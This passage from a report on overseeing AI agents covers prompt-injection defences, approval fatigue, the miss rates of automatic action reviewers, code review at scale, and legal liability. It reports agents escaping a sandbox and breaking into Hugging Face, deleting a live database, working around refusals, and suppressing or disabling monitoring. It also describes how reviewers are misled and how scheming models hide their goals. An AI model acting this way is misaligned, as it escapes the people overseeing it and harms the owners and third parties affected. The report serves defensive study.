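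That filter would also delete a lot of useful text. Only 2% of the hidden text addressed to agents was hostile, and two thirds was notes that projects leave for their own agents. Nakibly and Babo therefore recommend removing what outsiders hide and keeping what a project's own members and bots write. Filters for hidden text don't affect instructions in plain view.

**Removing one of the three ingredients.** This is the only one of these defences that can guarantee that an injected agent won't leak private data, because it works even if the model obeys the attacker completely. It also takes away abilities that the owner may want:

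| What the owner removes | How | What the agent can no longer do |
|---|---|---|
| Private data | Give an issue-sorting bot no keys or secrets | Any job that requires an account |
| Outsiders' text | Run the bot only on material from trusted people | Respond to strangers automatically |
| A way out | Block the network and public replies | Look things up online or answer anyone |

After the Trajectory Labs results, Willison asked for more independent confirmation and resolved to keep harmful data and tools out of agents' reach. That limit is guaranteed to hold only if software outside the model enforces it and the owner has found every route around it. Cline's bot had no publishing key of its own, but the shared files provided a route to one.

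When a maintainer must approve each run, outsiders' text can't reach the agent unless the maintainer approves. Isbarov and colleagues point out that withholding approval also withholds the automatic service, and that approving a run exposes the agent again.

The guarantee doesn't cover sabotage. A coding agent with no secrets and no network can still write a hidden weakness into the program it is editing. One of the 43 attacks was a feature request for a small game bot that included a secret reward for the person making the request. Limits on the agent's permissions would not have prevented that, so someone would have had to spot it in the finished code.

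The shop can't remove any of the ingredients, because its agent has to read strangers' emails, look up orders and reply, but it can limit them. Its software could show the agent only the orders on the account that the email concerns, and send replies only to the address already on that account. If an attacker forged a customer's address, the reply would go to the real customer. With these limits, the agent couldn't compare two customers' orders or write to a supplier about a missing lamp, so an employee would have to do both.

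## What replaces the person who clicked "approve", and does it work better?

People nearly always approve permission prompts. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of them but reject 39% of plans. It also reports that in June 2026 a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off.

A 97% approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because a perfectly attentive user would approve 99.9% of requests if one in a thousand were dangerous. The settings people choose are better evidence of how careful they are. Nearly half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules allow any command or any Python program. About 62% had either used the mode without prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

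Researchers call this approval fatigue, but the number of prompts is only part of the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and users' files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent proceed without asking. In 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to decide. For example, a prompt for "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code that file contains.

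*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may come from habit or a need to keep work moving rather than growing trust. A product that treats 50 clicks on "allow" as a standing preference could therefore give the agent permissions the user never meant to grant.

### A test with 1,053 people

To measure how often people stop dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for what looked like an ordinary coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of its original text, and the study recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, even if approved.

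The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and Claude Code's automatic reviewer stopped 937 (89%). The reviewer blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved and allowed only six that a tester had stopped. A person checking the 116 commands it allowed would therefore have stopped about 5% of them.

Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue explains that decline, but not why fresh testers missed about five in six dangerous commands. They may have been clicking through prompts from the start, or may not have understood what the commands would do.

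Anthropic ran this study on its own product and published it while making that product the default. The testers worked in a test environment on code they didn't own, so they had little to lose from a bad command. A programmer whose own database was at risk might read more carefully. But the testers also knew someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful. Willison accepts that automatic review is better than constant prompts, but points out that the reviewer still let 11% of the commands through.

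People did much better in an independent experiment. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant for a day of emails and travel. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who reviewed each action individually stopped 59.6% of these overreaching actions.

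The conditions were far easier than in a coding session. There were only 18 prompts, each described the action in plain language, and more than a third should have been refused. In Anthropic's study, by contrast, the one dangerous command was hidden among dozens of routine ones. People also disagreed about what counted as going too far. Of those asked to approve or refuse each action, only 21% let the assistant announce publicly that the user was travelling, but 88% let it call the airport to confirm a flight, although nobody had asked it to do either.

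For a second group in Yan's experiment, a model reviewed the actions first, and participants saw prompts only for those it flagged. The model flagged all seven unrequested actions, but participants made the final decision and stopped only 53.9% of them.

A third group wrote its own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money. This group did worst, stopping about 40%. It chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules and then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions it was asked about. Yan assigned some members of this group later than the others, so the assignment was not fully random.

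If attention runs out, asking about everything can be less safe than asking about less, as *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues from a model of tired reviewers. Anthropic's figures give a rough idea of the size of the effect. Suppose an agent makes 200 requests in a day and ten are dangerous. A person who sees all 200, stopping 17% of dangerous ones among the first 50 and 5% after that, would stop

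2.5 × 0.17 + 7.5 × 0.05 = 0.8 of the ten.

Now suppose a filter picks out the 20 riskiest requests, and these include nine of the ten. A person who sees only those 20 would stop about 1.5 of the nine (9 × 0.17). That is nearly twice as many for a tenth of the work, but still a poor result.

### How the automatic reviewers decide

Anthropic's automatic reviewer runs in Claude Code's auto mode. OpenAI released its equivalent for Codex, Auto-review, in April 2026. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* and OpenAI's documentation, both systems let most actions run unreviewed but differ in which actions they review.

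| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Runs without review | Most reading, and edits inside the project folder except to protected files | Whatever the sandbox and the user's rules already allow |
| Goes to the reviewer | Most shell commands, network access, outside tools and changes elsewhere on the computer | Requests to cross the sandbox's boundary, and tool calls that need approval |
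| What the reviewer receives | The user's messages, most of the agent's tool calls and the project's instruction file | The user's messages, the agent's visible updates, tool calls and their results |
| After a refusal | The agent tries another way | The agent must find a substantially safer way or ask the user |
| After repeated refusals | Prompts return after three in a row or 20 in total | The turn stops after three in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews |

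Anthropic explains that auto mode reviews an action in two stages. In the first, the model gives a yes-or-no answer, with instructions to block when in doubt. This is fast and takes little compute, but it blocks 8.5% of harmless actions. In the second, the model reasons at length about the blocked actions and releases those it classifies as acceptable, which cuts false alarms to 0.4%. But the second stage can't catch dangerous actions that the first stage missed, and it releases some that the first stage blocked, so the share that gets through rises from 6.6% to 17%.

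The reviewer has to decide whether the user authorised an action, which is harder than deciding whether the action is related to the user's goal. Anthropic instructs it to treat anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. "Can we fix this?" counts as a question, not an instruction to make changes. If the user writes "don't push", the reviewer should block any attempt to upload the code, even though auto mode normally allows it. But instructions given in conversation can be lost in compaction, so a rule in the settings file is safer.

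Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations before the reviewer reads the conversation. Otherwise, an agent trying to delete a colleague's files could write that the user had implicitly agreed, and the reviewer might accept that claim. Anthropic also removes tool results, so that instructions planted in them by outsiders don't reach the reviewer. These removals also deprive the reviewer of some useful evidence. If the agent tries to cancel job abc123, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent found that ID in a search or made it up.

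OpenAI's reviewer receives the tool results and can also look things up, though it seldom does. This gives it more evidence but also exposes it to hostile text in web pages. Neither company's reviewer receives the agent's private reasoning.

Because a refusal doesn't end the run, the agent can keep working at 2 a.m., when nobody can answer a question. It also gets another chance to do the wrong thing. If a reviewer blocks a dangerous action 83% of the time and each attempt is independent, at least one of three attempts gets through with probability

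1 − 0.83³ = 0.43.

Real attempts are not independent of one another. Both companies tell the agent not to work around a refusal, but one person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, saw the agent continue by another method, and could not tell whether it still respected the limit. The caps on repeated refusals exist partly for this reason.

Claude Code's cap has less effect in a non-interactive run, where nobody can answer a prompt. The blocked action doesn't run, but Claude keeps working.

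### How often the reviewers are wrong

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a snapshot of 10,000 actions by agents inside OpenAI. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them without review. Auto-review examined the other 720, approved 713 and denied seven. After four of the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. Manual approval would have interrupted people 720 times instead of three.

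The snapshot shows how much interruption Auto-review avoids. It can't show how much danger it stops, because it doesn't include how many of the seven denied actions were dangerous, or how many of the 9,993 others were. For that, both companies use actions they already know to be dangerous:

| Reviewer and test | Dangerous actions it missed |
|---|---|
| Auto mode: 52 real overeager actions | 17% |
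| Auto mode: 1,000 synthetic attempts to send out sensitive data | 5.7% |
| Auto mode: the planted commands in the tester study | 11% |
| Auto-review: synthetic overeager actions | 9.7% |
| Auto-review: synthetic prompt injections | 0.7% |

Auto-review's 9.7% miss rate means that it caught 90.3% of dangerous actions, a measure called recall. OpenAI's reviewer isn't necessarily better than Anthropic's, though. OpenAI made up its examples of overeager actions because its traffic contained too few, while Anthropic collected 52 from real sessions, and made-up cases are often more clear-cut. With only 52 real cases, sampling error alone means that auto mode's true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

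Anthropic examined the misses and found that the reviewer usually identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to the action. For example, when a user had written "clean up the PR", the reviewer treated this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the history of a shared project. Anthropic tried to correct this with better instructions but found none whose benefits outweighed their drawbacks.

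Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested auto mode on harder material by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The reviewer missed 12% of the attacks. After Anthropic made changes, the miss rate fell to 7%. Part of the second test used attacks that Anthropic had never had access to, so the improvement didn't come only from memorising the earlier ones.

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) got a much worse result in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They wrote 128 tasks in which the user's goal was clear but the target or the acceptable risk was not, and judged each of the agent's 253 changes. Auto mode let through 81% of the changes that went too far, partly because it doesn't review file edits inside the project, which made up 36.8% of all changes. Among the actions it did review, it missed 70.3% of those that went too far and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable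 ones.

Ji and colleagues deliberately chose ambiguous tasks and say their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%. But people write vague requests, particularly for jobs they want to leave running overnight. Anthropic has also changed auto mode many times since the test appeared in April, so the exact rates are probably out of date.

### Ten dangerous actions in 10,000

A miss rate and a false-alarm rate mean little until you know how common dangerous actions are. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions and ten of them are dangerous. With Anthropic's rates for auto mode, the reviewer lets through 10 × 0.17, or about two, and blocks 9,990 × 0.004, or about 40 harmless ones. People who stop 13.6% of dangerous actions let about nine through. The other experiments give quite different answers:

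| Reviewer | Dangerous actions let through | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, Anthropic's rates | 2 of 10 | 40 |
| Auto mode, Ji and colleagues' rates for reviewed actions | 7 of 10 | 3,187 |
| People, Anthropic's tester study | 9 of 10 | Not measured |
| People approving each action, Yan's experiment | 4 of 10 | 589 |

These rates come from different sets of tests, so the table can't show which reviewer is best. Even in the top row, the false-alarm rate comes from 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff, and the miss rate comes from the 52 overeager actions. Ordinary work also wouldn't produce 3,187 false alarms, because most requests are much clearer than Ji and colleagues' tasks.

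The table shows how much the results depend on the conditions. People do better than auto mode if you take Yan's figure for people and Ji's for auto mode, but much worse if you take Anthropic's figures for both. Only the tester study gave people and auto mode the same commands to review, so it is the best direct comparison despite its origins.

At Anthropic's rates, the reviewer blocks about 48 actions, of which only eight are dangerous. Anyone who reads the list of blocked actions in the morning will find five false alarms for every real problem, and may start to skim that list as well.

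The total number of actions matters as much as the miss rates. The share of dangerous commands that people missed in the tester study was about five times the share of overeager actions that auto mode misses. If an owner who no longer has to answer prompts runs more than five times as many actions, more dangerous ones get through than before. An increase that large is plausible, since agents' running time per researcher at OpenAI grew elevenfold between May and October.

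### Trying the command first

An automatic reviewer usually has the same problem as a person, because the text of a command may not reveal what it does. The command "make clean && make" normally deletes old build files and rebuilds a program, following instructions in a file called a Makefile. The command looks the same even if the Makefile also contains an instruction to delete the source code.

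Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built a system called Caper that runs each command before deciding whether to approve it:

1. Caper saves a snapshot of the container in which the agent is working.
2. It runs the command there with the network switched off, and records the files that the command reads or changes and any connections it attempts.
3. It reduces this record to a short report, typically under a kilobyte, and gives it to a separate model along with the user's request.
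4. If the model approves, Caper keeps the result and passes the output to the agent. Otherwise it restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

Wu and colleagues tested Caper on SABER, a set of 682 tasks in which an ordinary request can lead to harm, and on YoloFS-Ext, which has 102 tasks where a harmless-looking command runs a destructive tool. Each YoloFS-Ext task has a twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool, so blocking the twin is always a mistake.

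| Approval method | SABER tasks that ended in harm | YoloFS-Ext tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 71.6% | – |
| Claude Code auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| Caper in the researchers' own harness | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The fairest comparison is between the two middle rows, which use the same harness and models. Both used GPT-5.6 Luna as the reviewer, but auto mode normally uses Claude Sonnet 5, so the results probably understate how well auto mode works as Anthropic sells it. Even a better model, though, couldn't read a Makefile that wasn't included in its input.

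Wu and colleagues also had the model predict a command's effects from the files involved, without running the command. Harm on YoloFS-Ext fell to 3.9%, lower than with Caper, but the model blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins. Running the command therefore helps mainly by showing which suspicious-looking commands are safe. This matters for an overnight agent, which can't get much done if its reviewer refuses most of what it tries.

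Caper adds only about half a second to each approved command, and it cost 1.9 cents per SABER task, compared with 1.7 cents for the same reviewer without the reports. But agents completed fewer SABER tasks without harm under Caper (48.6%) than with no approval at all (57.4%), mostly because they declined or paused more often.

Restoring a snapshot can't recall an email or reverse a refund, so Caper is better suited to an agent that edits code than to the one that answers the online shop's customers. Caper also observes a command only once, and a program that behaves well in the test run might behave differently later. Neither set of tests included an attacker who knew about Caper.

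A snapshot can also move the human decision to the end of the job. In *Aegis OS* (Zhao, 2026), an agent works freely in a copy of the project, and a person approves the changes only before they go into the original. Zhao applied this design to logs of 52 real coding sessions with 28,087 tool calls. Prompting for each risky call would have interrupted the user on 28.5% to 53.3% of calls, depending on the rules, or roughly 150 to 290 times per session. Aegis OS would have interrupted on 1.12% of calls, or about six times per session, but each time the user would have had to review a finished set of changes instead of a single command.

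### Reviewing the finished work

Software teams already use pull requests to review changes, but agents now produce more of them than people can read. Anthropic says that Team and Enterprise customers who use auto mode submit about 25% more pull requests than others, although the busiest programmers may have been the first to adopt it. In Anthropic's main code repository, daily changes rose from about 2,500 in May 2026 to more than 30,000 in September, according to @IT's *まだPRで疲弊してるの？*, a Japanese summary of the company's review process. Reviewing 30,000 changes at ten minutes each would take 5,000 hours, a full day's work for 625 people.

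*How the Claude Code team does code review* (Osmani, Lunt and Wang, 2026) says the team aims to minimize human review time without increasing incidents or the number of changes it later has to undo. Every change goes through automatic tests, a review by Claude and a separate security review. In Claude's review, several agents look for bugs, other agents vote on each suspected bug, and the system reports those with enough votes. Voting removes false alarms, but it can also remove a real bug that only one agent noticed. An unresolved finding blocks the merge.

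A model then rates the risk of the change, which determines how many people must approve it:

| Risk | Examples | Human approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Documentation, wording, internal features | None, if the automatic reviews pass |
| Medium | Ordinary product changes, the automatic updater, Claude Code's standing instructions to the model | One |
| High | The riskiest code | Two |

A second model can flag a change for human review even if the rating doesn't require it. New features usually go to Anthropic's staff before customers, and the team can switch many of them off without releasing a new version. The team wants most changes to involve at most one person, who can be the author. GitHub's rule for Copilot is stricter, since the developer who requested the work can't approve it.

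Low-risk changes at Anthropic merge without human approval, and so do most changes in Vercel's largest repository now. By default, however, auto mode stops Claude from merging a pull request that no person has approved and from approving its own pull requests. The two policies are compatible because the Claude Code team's merge system determines whether to merge a change separately from the agent that wrote it.

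Between June and September, the number of merged pull requests in Claude Code more than doubled, while the share the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. That is encouraging, but it doesn't mean there were fewer bad changes. If merges exactly doubled and the revert rate fell by exactly 40%, the total number of reverts would rise by 20% (2 × 0.6 = 1.2). A revert also requires somebody to notice the fault. The team could have missed subtle problems that take longer than a summer to appear, and these may stay hidden for longer in code that nobody has read.

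Other companies have built similar systems. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes up to seven AI reviewers, each with a speciality such as security or documentation, and a coordinating agent that removes duplicate findings and judges how serious the rest are. Across tens of thousands of proposed changes, the system has approved clean code and blocked merges when it found serious problems. Before Cloudflare introduced the system, the typical wait for a first human review was often several hours.

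*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025) reports that by November 2025 a model was reviewing every pull request in OpenAI's internal repositories, and more than 80% of developers' reactions to its comments were positive. The reviewer works better when it can search the whole repository and run code. OpenAI found that a reviewer given only the changed lines answers faster but often misses how the changes affect the rest of the program. In the shop's discount bug, for instance, the checkout line that takes 10% off looks correct unless the reviewer knows that the basket has already taken 10% off.

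Positive reactions are a weak test of whether the reviewer's comments are right. Trębacz describes dismissing one comment and discovering only after an hour's work that it was correct. A developer with less time would have ignored it and merged the bug. It is even easier to make the opposite error and assume that code is safe because the reviewer found nothing. Trębacz says that some of OpenAI's developers had begun to do this.

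Another weakness is that the same model may write and review the code, as at OpenAI. Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of serious bugs. Together they miss 4% (0.2 × 0.2) if their mistakes are unrelated, but still 20% if they miss the same bugs. Two copies of one model probably fall somewhere in between. Giving the reviewer a fresh context, as Holloran does, keeps it from reading the author's justifications but doesn't add knowledge that the model lacks.

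### Where the makers still want a person

Both companies say their automatic reviewers reduce risk but don't eliminate it. Trębacz and colleagues write that OpenAI's human and automated testers found ways to mislead Auto-review into approving commands. OpenAI is fixing these cases, but Trębacz and colleagues don't expect any system of this kind to offer certainty. The reviewer is a model, so its decisions can change with the wording of the conversation, unlike a sandbox's limits.

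OpenAI also says that Auto-review doesn't protect against scheming, where a model deliberately hides its goals. Such a model could make a harmful request look innocent, or do the damage inside the sandbox, where its actions aren't sent to the reviewer. Anthropic's reviewer judges actions without reading the model's reasons for them, so it can still stop a dangerous action when the model conceals those reasons, but a plan made of harmless-looking steps would get past it. Both companies therefore recommend monitoring the model's reasoning as well, and OpenAI added a monitor for whole runs after its long-running model got around the limits on its work.

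For important live systems, Anthropic still advises people to review Claude's actions themselves. It says auto mode is a clear improvement for someone who had turned off all approval prompts, but arguably worse for someone who reads each one carefully. The advice to review actions is hard to follow if people miss 86% of dangerous commands, and nothing in Anthropic's study suggests that they read more carefully when a company tells them to.

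Careful review might be realistic if prompts were fewer and clearer. Anthropic has made auto mode the default for interactive sessions on every plan, but users can still require a prompt for particular commands. The shop's owner could let the agent edit and test code all night but require approval for any change to the live order database. The agent would have to leave that part of the job until morning, when the owner could read a single request listing the orders it would change.

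## Should agents run without sign-off, and who answers for them?

An owner who requires approval only for changes to the live database has decided how much control to give up. Researchers and developers disagree about which actions should need approval, and courts have barely begun to decide who pays when someone gets that wrong.

### Does giving up control always add risk?

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, argue that giving an agent more control increases the risk to people. They rank systems by how much the model decides. At the lowest level, the model's output doesn't affect what the program does next. At higher levels, it chooses which path the program takes, picks tools and their arguments, and decides whether to continue. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code.

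Mitchell and colleagues then consider how greater autonomy affects 14 values, such as accuracy and privacy. A more autonomous agent can be more helpful and efficient, but the risks to safety, security and privacy all grow. Their most concrete argument is about security. When an agent has a fixed set of functions, developers control what code it can reach and can block it from contacting third parties. An agent that writes its own code can cause breaches that no developer foresaw. They find no clear benefit in the highest level of autonomy and prefer systems in which people keep some control. All four worked at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents broke into 17 months after the paper came out.

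The paper defines "fully autonomous" in two ways. Its table of levels includes any agent that writes and runs code, while its text limits the term to agents that do so beyond predefined constraints. An ordinary Codex session in a sandbox meets the table's definition, so by the paper's argument nobody should have built it, but the text's definition makes it acceptable as long as the sandbox holds. The narrower definition is easier to defend, but it shifts the dispute to whether sandboxes hold. The paper also relies on earlier research and companies' descriptions of their products, so it has no measured rates of harm at each level.

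Anthropic, by contrast, argues in its February 2026 study of agents' autonomy that people can oversee an agent effectively without approving every action, as long as they can step in when it matters. It therefore opposes rules that require such approval, because they would slow work down without necessarily making it safer. This position suits Anthropic commercially because it sells agents, but its later tester study supports the argument. The testers approved 86% of dangerous commands, so they would lose little real control if the prompts disappeared.

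Mitchell and colleagues assume that people will use the control they keep, which Anthropic doubts. Anthropic assumes that somebody will notice a problem in time, which is also doubtful. It admits that software is unusually easy to supervise, since people can test and compare code before releasing it. In law, medicine or finance, checking an agent's work may take as much expertise as doing it. Nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's data came from software engineering, so its evidence is weighted towards work that is easy to supervise.

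The ability to step in also doesn't help much at 3 a.m. unless something pauses the run or wakes someone up. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) conclude from fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that agents need more than a human in the loop. For example, overseers have to know what the system can and can't do and be able to observe enough of it. Passi and Singh describe three practices (auditing work afterwards, monitoring it live and steering it), but an owner who is asleep during a run can only audit it afterwards.

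### Would you give an agent an employee's keys?

Employees do most of their work without asking permission, and their employers accept occasional mistakes. Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI want people to be able to trust agents like Codex with the same permissions. They wrote in April 2026 that this was not yet the case, though a footnote added that by "far future" they might mean late 2026. Their interim compromise was auto-review, in which a separate model decides whether the agent may cross a permission boundary. They reason that optimising an agent to finish its task creates pressure to treat the boundary as another obstacle, so a model with a narrower job should make the decision.

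Understanding AI's *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard*, an essay that predates the Hugging Face break-in, makes a good case for never granting such broad permissions. Companies give employees wide access because one person does many different jobs in a week, and the needs of each job are hard to predict. An agent's owner can instead create a fresh copy for each task, give it only the files that task needs and delete it afterwards. The agent's code goes through the same checks as a person's: automatic tests, review by an experienced programmer, and release to a small share of users before everyone else.

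The disagreement is over whether useful work requires broad, standing access. Fixing the shop's discount bug doesn't, but a personal assistant that rearranges a trip may need its owner's email, calendar and bank card at once, which makes it more like an employee. But an employee has a job and a reputation to lose, which gives an employer some protection that an agent's owner lacks.

### Will the limits hold as models improve?

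The essay's larger claim is that the methods companies already use to supervise people will also keep agents under control. It is a reply to a 2024 paper in which Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and several other AI researchers warned that competition might force companies, governments and militaries to cut back on expensive human checks. In their view, organisations that keep checking everything risk losing to those that don't, and the result could be an irreversible loss of control.

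Understanding AI answers that many organisations could already work faster by dropping reviews, but don't. Banks and hospitals keep them because one serious mistake can do more harm than the delay. Many big decisions also take a long time to carry out because they involve physical work. If an agent designs a factory in five minutes and construction takes a year, a month of human review adds little to the total time.

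Software has no such delay, and the critics' prediction looks better there. Vercel and Anthropic now merge many changes that no person has approved, and agents produce more code than people can read. But both companies can reverse a bad change quickly, so their decisions are weak evidence of what a hospital would do.

A reader commenting on the essay points out that a sandbox works only if the agent can't hack its way out, and human approval works only if the agent can't talk people into approving. The essay's author doesn't expect superintelligence, so the two may have agents of different abilities in mind.

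Agents make this problem worse because they can act continuously at little cost. Suppose a sandbox has a weakness that each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding. A person would probably give up long before finding it. Agents that make 10,000 independent attempts overnight have a 63% chance of finding it at least once, and a better model needs fewer attempts. OpenAI's long-running model showed the same persistence on a smaller scale when it spent an hour looking for a way out of its sandbox.

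The sceptic can answer that OpenAI's failures were ordinary engineering failures. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, makes a similar argument. The Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes him dismissing "science fiction fantasies of rogue AI" and blaming a company culture that put growth ahead of safety. In the same article, OpenAI comes closer to the critics' view, describing the attack as evidence that capable agents can work around technical controls when proper safeguards are missing.

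Both descriptions fit the facts, because OpenAI had left its agents a way out and they were good enough to find it. The sceptic and the critics disagree about whether a well-built barrier would hold against a much stronger model, and nobody can test that before the model exists. The UK's AI Security Institute wrote in November 2026 that there is no reliable evidence that today's safety techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems, according to Head Topics' *UK PM Burnham warns AI could outpace human control* (2026).

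Anthropic's approach also depends on monitoring, since people can intervene only if it reveals the problem. According to Business Report's *OpenAI's AI agents are now outworking humans*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues that reading a model's written reasoning is becoming a less reliable way to monitor it. Advanced models can manipulate that reasoning or finish a task without producing any useful reasoning.

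### Who pays for a deleted database?

Suppose a software company looks after an online shop's order records. An engineer there asks a coding agent to tidy up a test database, then goes home. The agent finds an access key in an unrelated file and deletes the live database, much as happened at PocketOS. The shop loses $40,000. The agent has no money and no legal standing, so the shop has to find a person or company to pay.

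The software company is the obvious target for a claim, because it has a contract with the shop and chose to use the agent. The company is unlikely to escape liability by blaming the software. In 2024 Air Canada suggested to a Canadian tribunal that the chatbot on its website was responsible for its own wrong advice about fares, but the tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about C$650 in damages. That decision doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned bad advice, not a destructive action.

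The shop still has to show that the company owes it money. Employers generally pay for harm that their employees carelessly cause at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. An agent isn't an employee in law, so the shop would probably have to prove that the company broke its contract with the shop or was careless itself. Leaving a live key where the agent could read it, or keeping no separate backup, would be good evidence of carelessness. Courts have not settled whether to treat an agent's mistake like an employee's. If they decide to, the company could have to pay even after taking every reasonable precaution.

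The shop could also sue the engineer who ran the agent, but an employer usually pays for an employee's carelessness at work and has more money. The engineer's choices matter mainly as evidence against the company. A freelancer who ran the same agent would have no employer to cover the loss.

**The product maker.** The software company may try to recover the money from the maker of the coding agent. Business software contracts commonly limit the maker's liability to roughly what the customer paid over the previous year. If the company pays $200 a month, that cap would be $2,400, or 6% of the loss.

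The shop never signed that contract, but suing the maker directly is also difficult. A revised EU product liability directive, which covers products sold after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and lets people claim for destroyed data. It excludes data used for professional purposes, so it could help someone who lost family photos but not the shop. In the United States, courts disagree about whether software counts as a product, and many restrict negligence claims over purely financial losses.

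If the engineer had approved the deletion, the maker could cite that approval in its defense, but if the maker's automatic reviewer approved it, the maker's software made a decision that a person used to make. Both OpenAI and Anthropic publish their reviewers' miss rates and warn that the reviewers don't eliminate risk. A maker could use those statements to show that it warned its customers, and a customer could use them to show that the maker knew about the danger. Courts have not yet decided which argument carries more weight.

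**The model maker.** One company makes both Claude Code and its model, but at PocketOS, Cursor made the product and Anthropic made the model. When the two are separate, the model maker could argue that it supplied a general component and that others chose the tools and permissions. It would be hard to prove that the model was at fault, since the same model can behave very differently in another harness.

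### What could California's suit settle?

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about safety and by letting its agents enter other organisations' systems without authorisation. It also alleges that the company's unsafe testing was a public nuisance, a legal term for something that affects a whole community or a considerable number of people.

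According to the complaint, OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Those reports do not amount to 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June.

The state wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of the roughly 700 agents in the Hugging Face attack as one violation, that would come to $1.75 million per defendant, or $3.5 million for the two OpenAI entities the state has named. OpenAI could easily pay that. The state's other requests could matter much more. It wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

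OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appears to single out one company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He also listed the company's response, including technical reports and stronger safeguards, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on either claim.

Bonta's office calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", which is probably the claim in the case most relevant to other owners. In law, carelessness usually means failing to guard against a harm that a sensible person would have foreseen. If a court accepts that OpenAI should have expected its agents to escape a weak sandbox, the next company to lose a database will find it harder to argue that it couldn't have foreseen the loss. KQED points out that OpenAI had told the models to hack, but not to break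 into another company's servers. An employer can sometimes avoid liability for an employee who acts far outside the job, but it is also unclear whether an agent's owner could do the same.

Even a clear win for California would leave much of the shop's problem unsolved, because the court won't have to divide responsibility among a user, an employer and two makers. OpenAI made the models, built the testing system and ran the tests.

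Florida's suit of June 2026 could help the shop more, although it concerns ChatGPT as a chatbot rather than an agent. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists negligence and strict liability among the claims. Strict liability doesn't require proof of carelessness, so a ruling that it applies to a language model would remove one of the hardest steps in a case like the shop's.

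### How can anyone prove what the agent did?

On 4 August, state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records about the safety of its evaluations, including any recommendations for more human monitoring. Their *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) warned of possible court sanctions if the company failed to do so, though it can preserve only what it recorded.

In the case of the deleted database, the hosting provider's log might show that someone used the engineer's access key to delete a volume at 1:14 a.m. That entry would look the same whether the engineer, the agent or an intruder had used the key. If the agent has its own account and key, the log identifies it, and the owner can cancel its access without locking out the engineer. The password-management company 1Password describes a customer who gave OpenClaw its own computer, email address and password account,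 as if it were a new hire. Claude's scheduled tasks, by contrast, act under their owner's name.

A separate account identifies the agent but doesn't explain the deletion. For that, investigators need the trigger, the owner's instructions, the model version, every tool call and result, and the automatic reviewer's decisions. Different records would move the blame in different directions:

| What the log shows | Who looks most at fault |
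|---|---|
| The engineer gave the agent the live key and turned off approvals | The engineer and the employer |
| The engineer banned changes to live data, but the harness lost that instruction when it summarised the transcript | The product maker |
| The automatic reviewer allowed a deletion that nobody had requested | The product maker |
| The model received the ban and requested the deletion anyway | The model maker, along with anyone who left the key within reach |

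The table is a guide to the likely arguments, not to the law, and a court could hold several parties responsible at once.

The model maker may be unable to supply this record. Anthropic has no reliable way to link separate requests from a customer's own agent into one session, so the complete record may exist only if the customer's harness saves it. The log also has to be stored where the agent can't change it. OpenAI reported in October that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off, according to the Associated Press account of the complaint.

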